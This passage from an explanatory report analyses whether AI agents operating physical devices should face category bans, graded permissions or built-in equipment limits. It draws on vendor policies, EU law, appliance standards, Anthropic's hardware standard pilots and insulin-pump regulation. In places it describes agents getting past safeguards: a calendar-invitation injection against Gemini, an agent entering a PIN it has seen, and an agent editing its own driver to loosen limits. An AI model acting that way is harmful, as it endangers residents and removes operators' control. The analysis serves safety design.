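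The standards are narrower than the reminder. They forbid helping to destroy or disrupt critical infrastructure, accessing critical systems without authorization, and interfering with military bases. The narrower reading is probably right. Anthropic's examples of critical infrastructure include medical devices, and if every action related to those were off limits, setting conditions for machines that adjust a patient's drugs would make no sense. But a utility whose agent shuts the wrong valve has disrupted the water supply, and Anthropic doesn't say whether an honest mistake counts as a violation. A utility would want that settled in writing before connecting an agent to its equipment.

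OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, address the same issue with a single rule, which forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The areas include critical infrastructure, medicine and product safety components, and an action counts as high-stakes if it materially affects someone's safety, rights or access to essential services.

The rule used to apply to decisions. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), OpenAI told users not to automate decisions about critical infrastructure or the safety components of products without human involvement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), from that October, still used the word "decisions". A user could have argued that an agent opening a valve was only carrying out a step, not making a decision. The new wording rules out that argument, which matters for any device with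 an actuator.

OpenAI's rule gives the waterworks a clearer answer than Anthropic's does, because it lets the agent run the pumps if a person reviews what it does. But OpenAI doesn't specify who should do the reviewing, what the pumps should do when the connection fails, or whether the review must happen before the agent acts. If a person reviews a valve command only afterward, the review could come too late to prevent a flood. OpenAI's list of areas doesn't include garage doors or delivery robots, although it offers the list only as examples.

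### Confirmation steps in the home

Smart-home companies built graded permissions into their software long before Claude or ChatGPT could operate anything. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect devices to its older voice assistant, describes three levels. The assistant carries out most commands, such as turning on a light, without further checks. For some, it asks "are you sure?" and waits for a yes. The most sensitive commands require a PIN. These include unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and opening a door, garage, gate or window.

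Google's levels can differ between actions on the same device. Locking a door can require only a yes, while unlocking it requires the PIN. A device maker can also make the level depend on the circumstances. In Google's example, the assistant asks for verification before opening a door unless the owner's key fob is nearby. This addresses much of the complaint that a vendor can't see who is at the door, because the fob provides some evidence of who is there.

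Amazon's assistant, Alexa, has similar graded permissions. Amazon leaves unlocking switched off until the user enables it in the Alexa app. To disarm an alarm by voice, the user must both opt in and set up a code. Amazon checks a new code itself and sends the command to the alarm company only if the code is correct. If the user keeps an existing alarm PIN, the alarm company checks it. Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles* requires a PIN or a one-time password to unlock a car. Wyze tells customers that they can't operate its garage door controller through Alexa until they have created a four-digit code.

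These checks are more effective than a contract clause because they stop the command. But the companies designed them for a person talking to a smart speaker. An agent that has seen the PIN can enter it itself, so the owner has to supply the PIN in a way the agent can't, such as through a prompt on the owner's phone.

By default, Home Assistant hides sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors from assistants until the householder chooses to expose them. This is a simple and fairly good safeguard, because people who never change the settings get the cautious version. An agent connected through an administrator's account can still bypass it.

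### The European Union's tiers

The EU AI Act sets legally binding rules for different tiers of risk. It bans some practices outright, including social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. It allows high-risk systems under strict conditions. Systems in the next tier have disclosure duties, such as chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act places few obligations on everything else.

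The Act does not ban AI control of any particular type of device. It covers machines through its high-risk tier, which they can enter by two routes. The first is for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law already requires an outside body to check the product. Lifts and many medical devices can qualify. The second is a list of sensitive uses, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. OpenAI's sensitive areas closely resemble this list.

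A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep records, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). A model vendor can close a company's account but can't impose a comparable fine.

Most of this isn't in force yet. The bans have applied since February 2025, but EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules take effect, a European waterworks that connects an agent to its pumps must follow older safety law and its vendor's contract.

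### Who assigns the grade

The obvious weakness of tiers is that the person who wants to use the machine often decides its tier. Under Anthropic's policy, the laboratory judges whether its liquid is hazardous and the factory judges whether its supervisor is qualified, and both save money by choosing the lower tier.

Even where software enforces a device's risk grade, the owner may choose the label that determines it. In the forum thread *Official Alexa Smart Home Skill for openHAB 2*, one user explains that a device in the category "garage door" requires a PIN to open by voice, and that anyone who doesn't want the PIN can use the category "door" instead. The change removes the PIN but leaves the door just as heavy. Most misgrading probably happens because owners want to skip a step, not because they have bad intentions.

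But misgrading doesn't necessarily make a ban better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory does 1,000 runs a year, 980 with harmless liquids and 20 with dangerous ones. An agent saves $20 a run and makes one serious error in 1,000 runs. An error costs $1,000 if the liquid is harmless and $2 million if it is dangerous. On average, the laboratory gains $19 from each harmless run the agent does and loses $1,980 from each dangerous one.

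| Rule for the agent | Result over a year |
|---|---|
| No runs | $0 |
| All runs | Loss of $20,980 |
| Harmless runs only, all graded correctly | Gain of $18,620 |
| Harmless runs only, 5 dangerous runs misgraded | Gain of $8,720 |
| Harmless runs only, 10 dangerous runs misgraded | Loss of $1,180 |

Here the staff would have to misgrade about half of the dangerous runs before a ban became the better choice. But this result depends heavily on the worst case. If an error with a dangerous liquid cost $20 million, a single misgraded run would cancel the whole year's gain. Self-grading is tolerable where mistakes are expensive but unwise where one could be catastrophic, which is a reason to keep some outright bans at the highest risk level of any graded system.

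Inspection would catch some of the misgrading, but model vendors inspect little in advance. OpenAI once did more. According to the changelog in its current policies, it reviewed developers' applications until October 2022, when it stopped making them wait for approval. The next month it stopped requiring developers to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. The timing is understandable, because reviewing each application by hand doesn't scale to a mass market.

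Anthropic also relies on monitoring. It may now act when it suspects a violation, rather than when it learns of one, a change that Rijo calls significant for every customer. Users are also responsible for what their agents do through connected tools, and Cornelißen (2026) remarks in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that "the agent did it on its own" is therefore no excuse. But monitoring shows Anthropic the conversation and the commands, not whether anyone is standing by the stop button or whether it works.

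This is a serious problem for grades in a contract, but it is probably worse for Meta's contractual ban on heavy machinery. Where a company controls the route to the device, it can enforce a grade much as it would enforce a ban. Google, for example, won't certify a device maker's connection to its assistant unless sensitive commands require the PIN, which amounts to a kind of inspection before customers get the product.

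The remaining worry is that vendors will gradually move machines into tiers with fewer safeguards. Each move takes only a small edit, which is easier to miss than the lifting of a ban. Vendors also have a constant incentive to do this, since every safeguard costs some customer money.

There is some evidence that vendors have loosened their restrictions. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to output that reaches consumers, excluding dealings between businesses, and linked the change to growing use by enterprises. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is partly fair because the 2024 text had already confined human review to material for the public and decisions about individuals. The 2026 version dropped automated journalism from the high-risk list. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer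 treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. These changes don't concern machines, and the sources don't prove that any of them had a commercial motive.

Most of the changes that do concern machines have made the rules stricter. Anthropic had no rules on physical actions and now requires controls for six kinds, in factories as well as for consumers. OpenAI extended its rule from decisions to actions. Google replaced a PIN for unlocking doors with a ban when it moved from its old assistant to Gemini. So a gradual loosening of the rules isn't inevitable, at least while few customers have much money at stake in agents that move things.

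That will change if the robots sell, because a delivery company with 5,000 robots will want each supervisor to oversee as many as possible. Anthropic requires a person who is "able to observe" the equipment and stop it, but sets no maximum number of machines per person. It could accept one supervisor for three robots this year and one for 50 a few years later without changing the policy.

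## The case for limits built into the equipment

A delivery robot that can't hit anyone hard enough to hurt them would be fairly safe with one supervisor for 50 machines, and possibly with none. People who favor independent limits want vendors to build as much equipment as possible with such limits, so that an agent could send it any command without causing serious harm.

The best argument for building limits into the equipment is that nobody has to predict how the model will behave. A vendor that bans or grades commands has to guess what agents will try, and nobody can test every prompt. A robot arm has perhaps six joints, each with a top speed that an engineer can measure in an afternoon. The measurement stays valid when the vendor replaces the model, or when a command comes from a rival platform, an amateur's script or a person who presses the wrong button.

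A built-in speed limit can also make a machine much less dangerous. The kinetic energy of a moving part is half its mass times the square of its speed, so an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts carries 20 joules at two meters a second but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of a meter a second.

The speed limit makes every movement take eight times as long, which few factories would accept all day. A factory could let the arm run fast when nobody is near, but then safety depends on a sensor that detects people. A slow arm holding a scalpel can still cut someone, so the right limit depends partly on what the arm is holding.

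### How the Model Hardware Standard works

On August 27, 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for letting agents operate physical devices. Any company's model can use it. The standard began as a collaboration with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia. Selected laboratories and manufacturers are trying it, and Anthropic plans to make it open source.

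Connecting a laboratory heater, for example, would go roughly like this:

1. **Driver.** The laboratory installs a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. Every MHS driver offers the same basic commands, such as a "read" command to get the temperature and a "write" command to set it.
2. **Tags.** The user describes the heater in ordinary language, including facts that the code doesn't reveal. For a robot arm, this might be its weight. The user can type these tags or answer questions from an agent.
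3. **Reference file.** The driver turns the tags into a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.
4. **Control.** The agent finds the heater on the network, reads the file, and sends commands through MCP, a command line or code.
5. **Scripts.** For long or fast jobs, the agent writes a script that chains commands together, often across several devices. The script then runs without the model reasoning at each step.

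In Anthropic's tests, Claude moved a laser slightly, checked the beam through a camera, and repeated this until it learned how the movements affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

Scripts have mixed effects on safety. A person can read a script before running it, and an instruction hidden in a later email can't change it. But a script with a mistake repeats it at full speed, with no model to react if a camera shows smoke. Limits in the equipment matter more in that case, because they may be the only safeguard that acts fast enough.

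### What the first users found

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, has published the most detailed results. Its machines need lasers that stay at an exact frequency, and a knock or temperature change can shift a laser off it. An expert used to spend five to ten minutes restoring the frequency, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night. QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a test rig with about $700,000 of hardware connected through MHS. Claude tested ways to restore the frequency on the real laser and wrote a program to do it.

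According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the team disturbed the laser 700 times, in seven ways. The program restored it 695 times, or 99.3 percent, within about 14 seconds even in the hardest cases. It correctly reported that it had failed the other five times. The laser also slipped 43 times by itself during the pilot, and the program fixed it every time.

This is impressive, but it is mainly evidence of Claude's engineering skill. The finished program contains no language model, so the 99.3 percent figure doesn't measure how safely an agent operates a machine.

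QuEra's second experiment is more relevant. Claude itself adjusted 12 linked settings while the laser was running, and made about 12,500 trials. Whenever a setting made the laser lose its lock, the system detected it and reversed the change. Supporters of independent limits hope for this kind of result. The agent explored freely overnight, and its mistakes did little harm because losing a laser lock only wastes time. But a system can't reverse the injury when a robot crushes somebody's hand, so a limit on a robot has to act beforehand. QuEra also doesn't describe any trial in which someone tried to make the agent exceed its limits.

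Engineers reviewed every step of the pilot, and QuEra's laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing "things that looked right and were not".

Researchers at Genentech, a biotechnology company, had a similar experience when they used MHS to automate a standard protein test that involves a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude treated as software bugs until the researchers explained that the problem was physical.

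The foam incident is a fairly good argument for independent limits. An agent that confuses a wet sample with a coding error shouldn't decide when a pump's pressure is too high, and a pressure limit works even if the agent's diagnosis is wrong. A pressure limit wouldn't have saved the samples, though. The experiment may have failed with every command within bounds.

Other partners mostly reported faster work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster, with an agent coordinating instruments on three computers that couldn't otherwise communicate. Results like this will make people want to connect more equipment.

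### Who writes the limits, and what enforces them

Under MHS, both the user and the device maker can write the limits. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that specifies how fast and through which angles an AI may move a heavy arm. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that Anthropic is working with manufacturers on devices that come with MHS preloaded.

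A maker's limits are probably more trustworthy, because the maker knows what the motor and gears can do. But the maker doesn't know that a laboratory has put the arm next to a doorway. The sensible arrangement would let the user tighten the maker's limits but never loosen them.

Users do loosen limits when they can. AB Dynamics sells robots that drive test cars, and its *Important Safety Instructions Driving Robots* (2024) warns that very high software limits can "effectively disable an important safety function". MAB Robotics' *Safety* describes a motor drive that shuts down if it receives no message for 250 milliseconds. The user can extend that time to two seconds, or turn the protection off by entering zero. The company advises against zero, but some customers will surely choose it because a motor that stops whenever the connection falters is annoying.

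An agent can also help write the limits, since MHS allows it to interview the user and fill in the tags. If a researcher misremembers the weight of an arm, the wrong number could go straight into the reference file. Anthropic doesn't say who, if anyone, must check it. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that Anthropic's announcement also doesn't cover who may connect, how to protect the driver from tampering, or what records to keep. Anthropic plans to build safety tests with its partners during the preview and to publish guidance with the open-source version.

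A correct number is of little use if nothing enforces it. Suppose that a heater should never exceed 60°C and an agent wants 90°C.

| Where the limit is | What happens | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the reference file | The model reads the limit and probably doesn't ask | A mistake, or a hidden instruction |
| In the driver | The driver rejects the command | A route around the driver, or a change to its settings |
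| In the heater's controller | The heater stays at 60°C | New controller software, or a faulty sensor |
| In a separate thermal cut-out | The power goes off if the heater gets too hot | A broken cut-out, or somebody with a screwdriver |

QuEra says MHS enforces limits and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". That rules out the first row and fits Anthropic's requirement that limits not depend on the model's output. But in its press release, QuEra (2026) says agents operate within the limits "by default", which leaves open whether somebody can change the default. If the agent has command-line access to the computer that runs the driver, it may be able to edit the driver. A careful laboratory would run the driver on a machine where the agent can't change any files.

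People who automated equipment before language models often didn't trust driver software alone. One telescope driver, hosted by the University of Louisville, is programmed to keep the telescope from hitting its own stand. Its developer still strongly recommends adding mechanical switches to the motor's power supply if the telescope will be left unattended. Similarly, according to a manual on ManualsLib for a family of mobile robots, the speed settings in the robot's ordinary software "have no effect on the safety system", which reports a fault if the robot goes too fast.

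Some equipment has no programming interface, so agents can't control it by sending commands. Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add interfaces, which will make the equipment more useful but also remove a very effective limit.

### Google's cooling system

In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centers. An earlier version had only recommended settings to the staff.

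Every five minutes the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It then chose the actions that would save the most energy while meeting safety constraints written by the operators. The local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If something went wrong, the local system could return to ordinary fixed rules, and the operators could take over at any time.

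Google reported average energy savings of around 30 percent. It could probably have saved more, but it kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed.

This is good evidence that an AI can be useful while a simpler controller can override it. It was also an easy case. The dangers mostly involved temperatures and pressures, which sensors measure well, and Google owned the model, the controllers and the building. The operators who wrote the limits would have had to deal with an overheated hall themselves. The system didn't read emails or calendar invitations, so a stranger couldn't redirect it by sending instructions that way.

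### Rules for starting appliances from afar

The people who write product standards have spent decades on a closely related question, which is what somebody may start without being in the room. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to an international safety standard, defines remote operation as control by a command that can come from out of sight of the appliance. An agent's command would normally count. The amendment sets four conditions:

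- Somebody must first set a control on the appliance to remote operation by hand, and the appliance must show that it is in this mode.
- The user must set the running time before the appliance starts, unless it switches itself off at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously.
- Controls on the appliance take priority over remote commands.
- The appliance must have a stop switch that is easy to see and reach.

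The first and last conditions don't apply to appliances that can run remotely without creating a hazard, such as fans and refrigerators. The IEC has since added specific requirements for remotely operated ovens and induction hobs, according to IECEE's *IEC 60335-2-6:2024* (2024).

Requiring someone to turn a knob on the oven to allow remote control is a clever safeguard because an agent without a body can't do it. The setting shows that someone at the oven once chose to allow remote control, but not that the oven is empty today.

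UL 858, the US standard for household electric ranges, is more detailed. The testing company Intertek sets out the rules for ovens and cooktops in its *Standards Update Notice* (2018) for customers. Its *Standards Update Notice* (2023) adds an exception for induction cooktops that regulate their own temperature. Federal law covers garage doors, and LegalFix's *Unattended operation requirements* reprints that law.

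| Action from afar | Allowed? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Start baking | Yes | Somebody has enabled remote operation at the oven |
| Start self-cleaning | Yes | Somebody has selected both self-cleaning and remote mode at the oven, and the door has locked |
| Switch on a cooktop burner | No | None that would permit it |
| Adjust an induction burner that is already on | Yes | Remote mode set by hand; burner switched on by hand in two steps; temperature setting no higher than 600°F (316°C); remote use or the target setting shown on the appliance |
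| Switch off a cooktop | Yes | The appliance confirms that it received and carried out the command |
| Close a garage door | Yes | Suitable door; feature deliberately enabled; alarm first; protection against trapping people |
| Open a garage door | Yes | The conditions for unattended closing don't apply |

For induction cooking, a separate function must keep the burner from overheating. If the temperature sensor isn't part of the cooktop, the system must also detect missing feedback, such as when a cook leaves the thermometer on the counter, and turn off the burner within two minutes. Since August 2, 2026, testers checking whether oil could catch fire must include the pan or sensor that the maker specifies for remote cooking, with an exception for some liquid probes, according to Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2024).

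The garage-door rule requires a light to flash and an alarm to sound for at least five seconds before the door closes unattended, and the alarm must reach at least 45 decibels ten feet away. Pressing any wall button, remote or keypad during the warning cancels the closing, and pressing one while the door is moving stops the door. If the door meets an obstacle and reverses, the system may try once more. After a second failure, someone must use an ordinary door control before unattended closing can resume.

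The rule bans unattended closing for one-piece and swinging garage doors. The Consumer Product Safety Commission explains that the opener itself must also be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds. An add-on that connects the opener to the internet may not interfere with this protection.

These conditions replaced something close to a ban. In *Installing “Unattended Operation” GDO Devices*, Hetzel (2006) told a reader who asked about selling automatic closers that DASMA, the garage-door makers' trade body, did not consider them compliant with the safety standard. DASMA was already working on new wording. Its later guide (DASMA, 2020) explains to customers how the alarm and the flashing light work. The cooktop rules loosened in much the same way once induction burners could control their own temperature.

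Product standards therefore mix all three positions. UL 858 has a category ban on turning on burners remotely, graded conditions for ovens, and an independent limit on temperature. The appliance itself enforces all three, so a cooktop that can't start remotely won't start whether the command comes from Google, Home Assistant or an agent's own code.

UL 858 also bars users from reprogramming any protective function, though they may upload cooking programs remotely. Makers can still change some of these functions, and a 2025 revision described by Intertek adds rules for remote updates to safety software. Such updates let a maker repair a faulty limit in every kitchen at once, but an attacker who gained control of them could presumably remove the limit just as widely, which isn't possible with a thermal fuse.

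### Europe's Machinery Regulation

On January 20, 2027, new rules for machinery will apply across the EU under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
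- machinery with built-in systems of this kind.

A safety function carries out a protective measure, so its failure puts people at greater risk. A camera system that learns to recognize hands and stops a press before it closes on them is a plausible example. An agent that moves a robot arm while a separate controller limits the arm's speed probably isn't, because people's safety doesn't depend on the agent. A maker can therefore avoid the extra assessment by keeping learned software out of the protective part. This gives makers a financial reason to build independent limits, whether or not lawmakers intended it.

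The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after installation, or also those that stopped learning after training (Cristal Standards, 2025). Most AI in machinery is the second kind. On the narrow reading, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model before selling it, even if the model is bad at recognizing hands.

TNW suggests that people who write MHS files may discover they have written "a regulated safety component". This is possible, but the legal definition covers software only if somebody supplies it separately from the machine, the machine can work without it, and a failure of the software endangers people.

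A laboratory that writes a file for its own arm hasn't put anything on the market. An arm maker that builds the file into its product hasn't supplied it separately, although the whole arm must still comply. The regulation is most likely to apply to the file itself when a company publishes ready-made files for other companies' arms. Giving them away wouldn't necessarily exempt them, since the regulation also covers free products that a business supplies. The file would still have to perform a safety function to be covered. A file that the driver uses to block fast movements looks much more like a protective device than one that only informs the agent of a speed limit, which resembles a page from a manual.

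Even then, the company probably wouldn't need an outside assessor under the machine-learning categories, because a file that fixes an arm's top speed doesn't evolve, even if an agent helped write it.

An owner who connects an agent to an existing machine can take on a manufacturer's legal duties. If the connection creates a new hazard that the maker didn't plan for, and the machine needs new guards as a result, the change may count as a "substantial modification", which can make the owner responsible for those duties.

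The regulation doesn't cover many of the places where people use agents. It excludes most household appliances, which come under other EU law, and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. QuEra's test rig might qualify for the laboratory exclusion if it were in Europe, but a robot arm that a laboratory bought from a catalog probably wouldn't.

### Guests and burglars

The main objection to relying on independent limits is that they respond to physical quantities, not to a person's purpose. Each limit compares a measurement with a threshold, and no threshold can allow a good use and stop a bad one if both produce the same measurement. A force limit on a front-door lock, for example, either lets in both the guest and the burglar or keeps both out.

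The calendar attack on Gemini shows how much these limits fail to prevent, since nothing suggests that the shutters or the boiler exceeded them. The IEC's 2006 examples of appliances that can run remotely without a hazard include storage water heaters and the motors for rolling shutters, doors and gates. That is reasonable if the hazard is a burn or a crushed finger, but it doesn't protect a resident from a stranger who opens the shutters. The US garage-door rule has the same gap, since it requires an alarm to protect children when the door closes but none when the door opens, even if that lets in a thief.

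Built-in limits stop some misuse. A robot arm too weak to break a bone can't break one even if an attacker controls it. Limits work against an attacker when the harm depends directly on a quantity the equipment measures. They work much less well when the harm comes from what happens afterward, as with an open door, or from a combination of devices. A liquid handler can dispense permitted amounts of two chemicals that produce a toxic gas when mixed. MHS makes such combinations easier because it lets one agent run many instruments at once, so a laboratory needs limits on the whole procedure as well as on each machine.

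Anthropic seems to recognize that limits built into the equipment are not enough, since it is preparing a separate "physical safety roadmap" to strengthen its policies and enforcement against misuse.

A defender of built-in limits could reply that equipment can measure more than force and heat. A lock could check for the owner's key fob, as in Google's example for its older assistant. But the lock would then be checking permission, and it would open for a thief who had stolen the fob.

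In the nineteenth century, banks adopted time locks, which keep a vault shut until a set hour even if a robber captures a manager who knows the combination. The lock works against misuse because it stays shut whatever a person's purpose. A front door that rejected every remote command between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. would give a household some of the same protection, but nobody could unlock it remotely for a teenager who came home at midnight without a key.

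## Does the danger lie in the device or in its use? Evidence from medical device classes

A smart plug is a socket that software can switch on and off. If the plug powers a lamp, an agent can switch it all day with little risk. If it powers a space heater, turning it on in an empty house could start a fire. If it powers a home ventilator, turning it off is dangerous because the patient can't breathe without the machine. The home platform registers the same device with the same two commands in all three cases.

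Banning a category of device works only if the category predicts danger, and "smart plug" barely does, because the danger depends on what is plugged in. Banning agents from smart plugs would keep them from controlling millions of lamps in order to protect the much smaller number of people who plug in heaters. Allowing agents only to turn plugs off would protect people with heaters but put anyone with a ventilator plugged in at risk.

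Some plugs measure power, which helps a little. A heater may draw 1,500 watts and an LED lamp 10, so a platform could stop agents from turning on anything that drew more than, say, 500 watts the last time it ran. But a ventilator can draw about as much as an old 60-watt bulb, so a power reading can't show whether somebody depends on the device.

Similarly, makers often sell general-purpose robot arms without a tool at the end. Buyers attach a gripper, a welding torch or a needle, so most of the danger may come from a part bought separately.

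Doors are a difficult case because neither opening nor closing them is reliably safe. Opening a garden door may let a toddler reach a swimming pool, and closing a heavy powered door can crush a hand.

### Device, action or context

A rule for agents can name a type of device, an action, or an action in context. Google's rule against unlocking doors names an action. For a smart plug, the options look like this:

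| What the rule names | Example | Information needed | Who has it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device type | Agents may not control plugs | The type of device | The platform, from the maker's description | Blocks the lamp along with the heater |
| Action | Agents may turn plugs off but not on | The type and the command | The platform | Lets an agent turn off the ventilator |
| Action in context | Agents may not turn on a heater when nobody is home | What is plugged in, who is there, and the command | The householder, the heater's maker and various sensors, each in part | Nobody may have the whole picture, and some of it may be out of date |

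The last kind of rule is the best if someone can supply the information. *Physical AI Safety*, a post on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, proposes a way to supply it. The post judges each action and treats the device only as the place where the action takes effect. The maker attaches permanent labels to each action, such as "no unattended use" or "six hours at most". The user adds what the action is for, such as warming a bedroom before a child goes to sleep. The agent may connect these statements but may not guess missing information.

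Before an action runs, someone must have answered nine questions about it. One is whether stopping the action would cause a problem. Most safety rules for appliances leave this question out because they rest on the assumption that off is safe. If any answer is missing, the system blocks the action and explains why.

This division of labor is sensible for an air conditioner, whose maker knows that a sudden power cut can damage the compressor. It doesn't work for the smart plug, because the plug's maker can't know what a customer will plug into it. The heater's maker knows that the heater needs watching but can't attach a label to it if it has no chip. Householders would then have to answer nine questions even for a lamp, and most would probably click through without thinking about the answers.

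Users can also override some labels. In one example in *Physical AI Safety*, the maker limits a cat feeder to two uses a day, and the agent asks the owner whether to exceed that limit. An extra meal won't hurt most cats, but a label that the user can override shouldn't be a heater's only limit.

### Intended use in medicine

Medical regulators also face too many kinds of device to write a rule for each. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify EU device law, cites an estimate of two million kinds of medical device on the world market, in more than 7,000 groups. American and European law both sort devices into a few classes, and the class depends heavily on intended use, the purpose for which a maker offers a product.

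| Class | What the maker must broadly do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| US class I | Follow general controls, such as registration and accurate labels; usually no review before sale | Tongue depressor |
| US class II | Also meet special controls written for that type of device; usually show that the product is equivalent to one already on sale | Powered wheelchair |
| US class III | Get premarket approval, with evidence for that particular product | Replacement heart valve |
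| EU class I | Mostly declare that the product complies | Sticking plaster |
| EU class IIa | Let an outside body audit the company and check a sample of its technical files | Hearing aid |
| EU class IIb | The same, with closer checks for some products, such as certain pumps that deliver drugs | Ventilator |
| EU class III | Have an outside body examine the product's full technical file and clinical evidence | Pacemaker |

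The classification rules annexed to the EU's Medical Devices Regulation apply according to a device's intended purpose. If a maker lists several uses, the most critical one can determine the class. If two rules fit, the stricter one applies. Software that drives a device takes the device's class, so a maker can't get a lower class by moving the risky decisions into an app.

Under this system, the same robot arm could be classified in several ways. If a company sells it to put food on plates in a restaurant, it isn't a medical device. If the company sells it to feed people who can't lift a spoon, it probably is one, and selling it for surgery would put it in a higher class. The motors are the same in each case, but the company claims a different use and must produce evidence for that claim.

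Makers choose their device's stated purpose, and many are fairly honest about it because a narrow claim loses them sales. A maker could claim a modest purpose and hope that customers use the product for something riskier, but it then can't advertise the riskier use, and hospitals are reluctant to buy equipment for a job its maker won't vouch for.

American law also has a strict default. A new type of device with no equivalent on the market goes into class III automatically, "regardless of the level of risk posed", according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). The company that invented it can then ask FDA to move it to a lower class. If FDA agrees, later companies can show that their products are equivalent to the first one. This route is much cheaper, with a standard FDA fee that is 4.5 percent of the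 fee for premarket approval.

The default resembles a category ban that can be lifted with evidence. Any unfamiliar device starts in the strictest class, so nobody has to list every dangerous invention beforehand. The first company that wants access pays for the evidence, and later companies benefit from it.

### Insulin pumps that take orders from software

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too much insulin can kill within hours, and too little can also kill, usually more slowly. An insulin pump therefore has no harmless setting. It is also one of the few dangerous actuators that regulators have let software control at home without a person approving each command.

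An automated insulin system has a sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose. The controller is software that calculates the dose and, according to FDA's database, raises or lowers the flow of insulin from a compatible pump. According to its separate FDA entry, the pump has its own software, which runs an electric motor.

The FDA gradually allowed software to control more of insulin delivery. In 2013 it approved a system that could stop the insulin when glucose fell too low. In 2016 it approved one that could also adjust the background flow of insulin, although users still had to enter their meals. The FDA reviewed each as a complete class III system, so a company that wanted to swap in another firm's sensor needed new approval.

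FDA then began approving the parts separately. According to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organization, older glucose monitors were in class III until FDA created a class II category for sensors that can send data to other devices, starting with the Dexcom G6. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) later added that category to the federal code. FDA put a pump from Tandem Diabetes Care in class II in February 2019 and Tandem's controller, Control-IQ, in the same class that December.

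Approving parts takes much less work than approving whole systems. Four sensors, four controllers and four pumps are only 12 parts, but they can form 64 systems. Two good parts may still work badly together, and many of FDA's special controls address this danger.

For the controller, the main ones are:

- **Named partners.** It may take glucose readings only from sensors cleared for this purpose and command only pumps cleared for it, unless FDA accepts an alternative. The label must list the compatible devices and drugs.
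- **Clinical evidence.** The maker must show how the controller performs in the people who will use it. Without evidence that it is safe for children, the label must warn against giving it to them.
- **Lost connections.** Treatment must stay safe when a link drops and when it comes back.
- **Records.** The controller must store its commands, the replies, any alarms and any malfunctions, so that someone can work out afterward which part failed.
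- **Shared responsibility.** The maker must agree with the makers of the other parts on who handles complaints and investigates injuries.

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) sets separate requirements for the pump. It must pair securely with a controller, keep working safely if it receives a value outside the permitted range, and record all the insulin it delivers. The maker must also handle controller commands that conflict with ones the pump already has. If the connection fails, the pump might return to a preprogrammed safe rate.

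According to an FDA file republished by the consulting firm Innolitics, the Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that sticks to the skin, switches to a limited mode if it gets no sensor readings for 20 minutes. In that mode, the user receives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. The pump resumes full automation when valid readings return.

The pump's list is in some ways the more important one. An engineer testing the pump doesn't need to know how the controller works, only that the pump can handle bad values, missing signals and contradictory commands. This is close to the argument for independent limits, but those limits leave a large gap, because a dose can be within the pump's range and still be far too much for a person who has just skipped lunch. Only the controller can catch that mistake, so FDA wants clinical evidence for the controller as well.

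FDA also distinguishes between levels of control over the same insulin pump. Its *Product Classification* lists controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin separately from those that calculate doses, though both come under the same regulation. Stopping insulin for a short time is usually much less dangerous than giving too much, so it made sense to trust software with stopping first. A vendor could give agents control of other actuators in the same order, for instance by letting them close a valve long before letting them open it. But someone has to work out which action is safer for each machine, because with a ventilator, stopping is the more dangerous one.

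When FDA authorized Control-IQ, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin "can still occur", as MobiHealthNews reported, and it listed lost connections and hacking as further risks. Class II means that FDA thinks the special controls give reasonable assurance of safety, not that the device poses a medium level of danger.

FDA's recent decisions follow the same pattern. In December 2025, FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in class II (FDA, 2025). In February 2026, it cleared a Medtronic program that predicts low glucose (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). The Medtronic program has no screen or buttons of its own and works through a compatible pump and an app. Both programs have one narrow job, which makes them much easier to test than an AI agent that also handles unrelated tasks.

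### Why Europe uses a higher class

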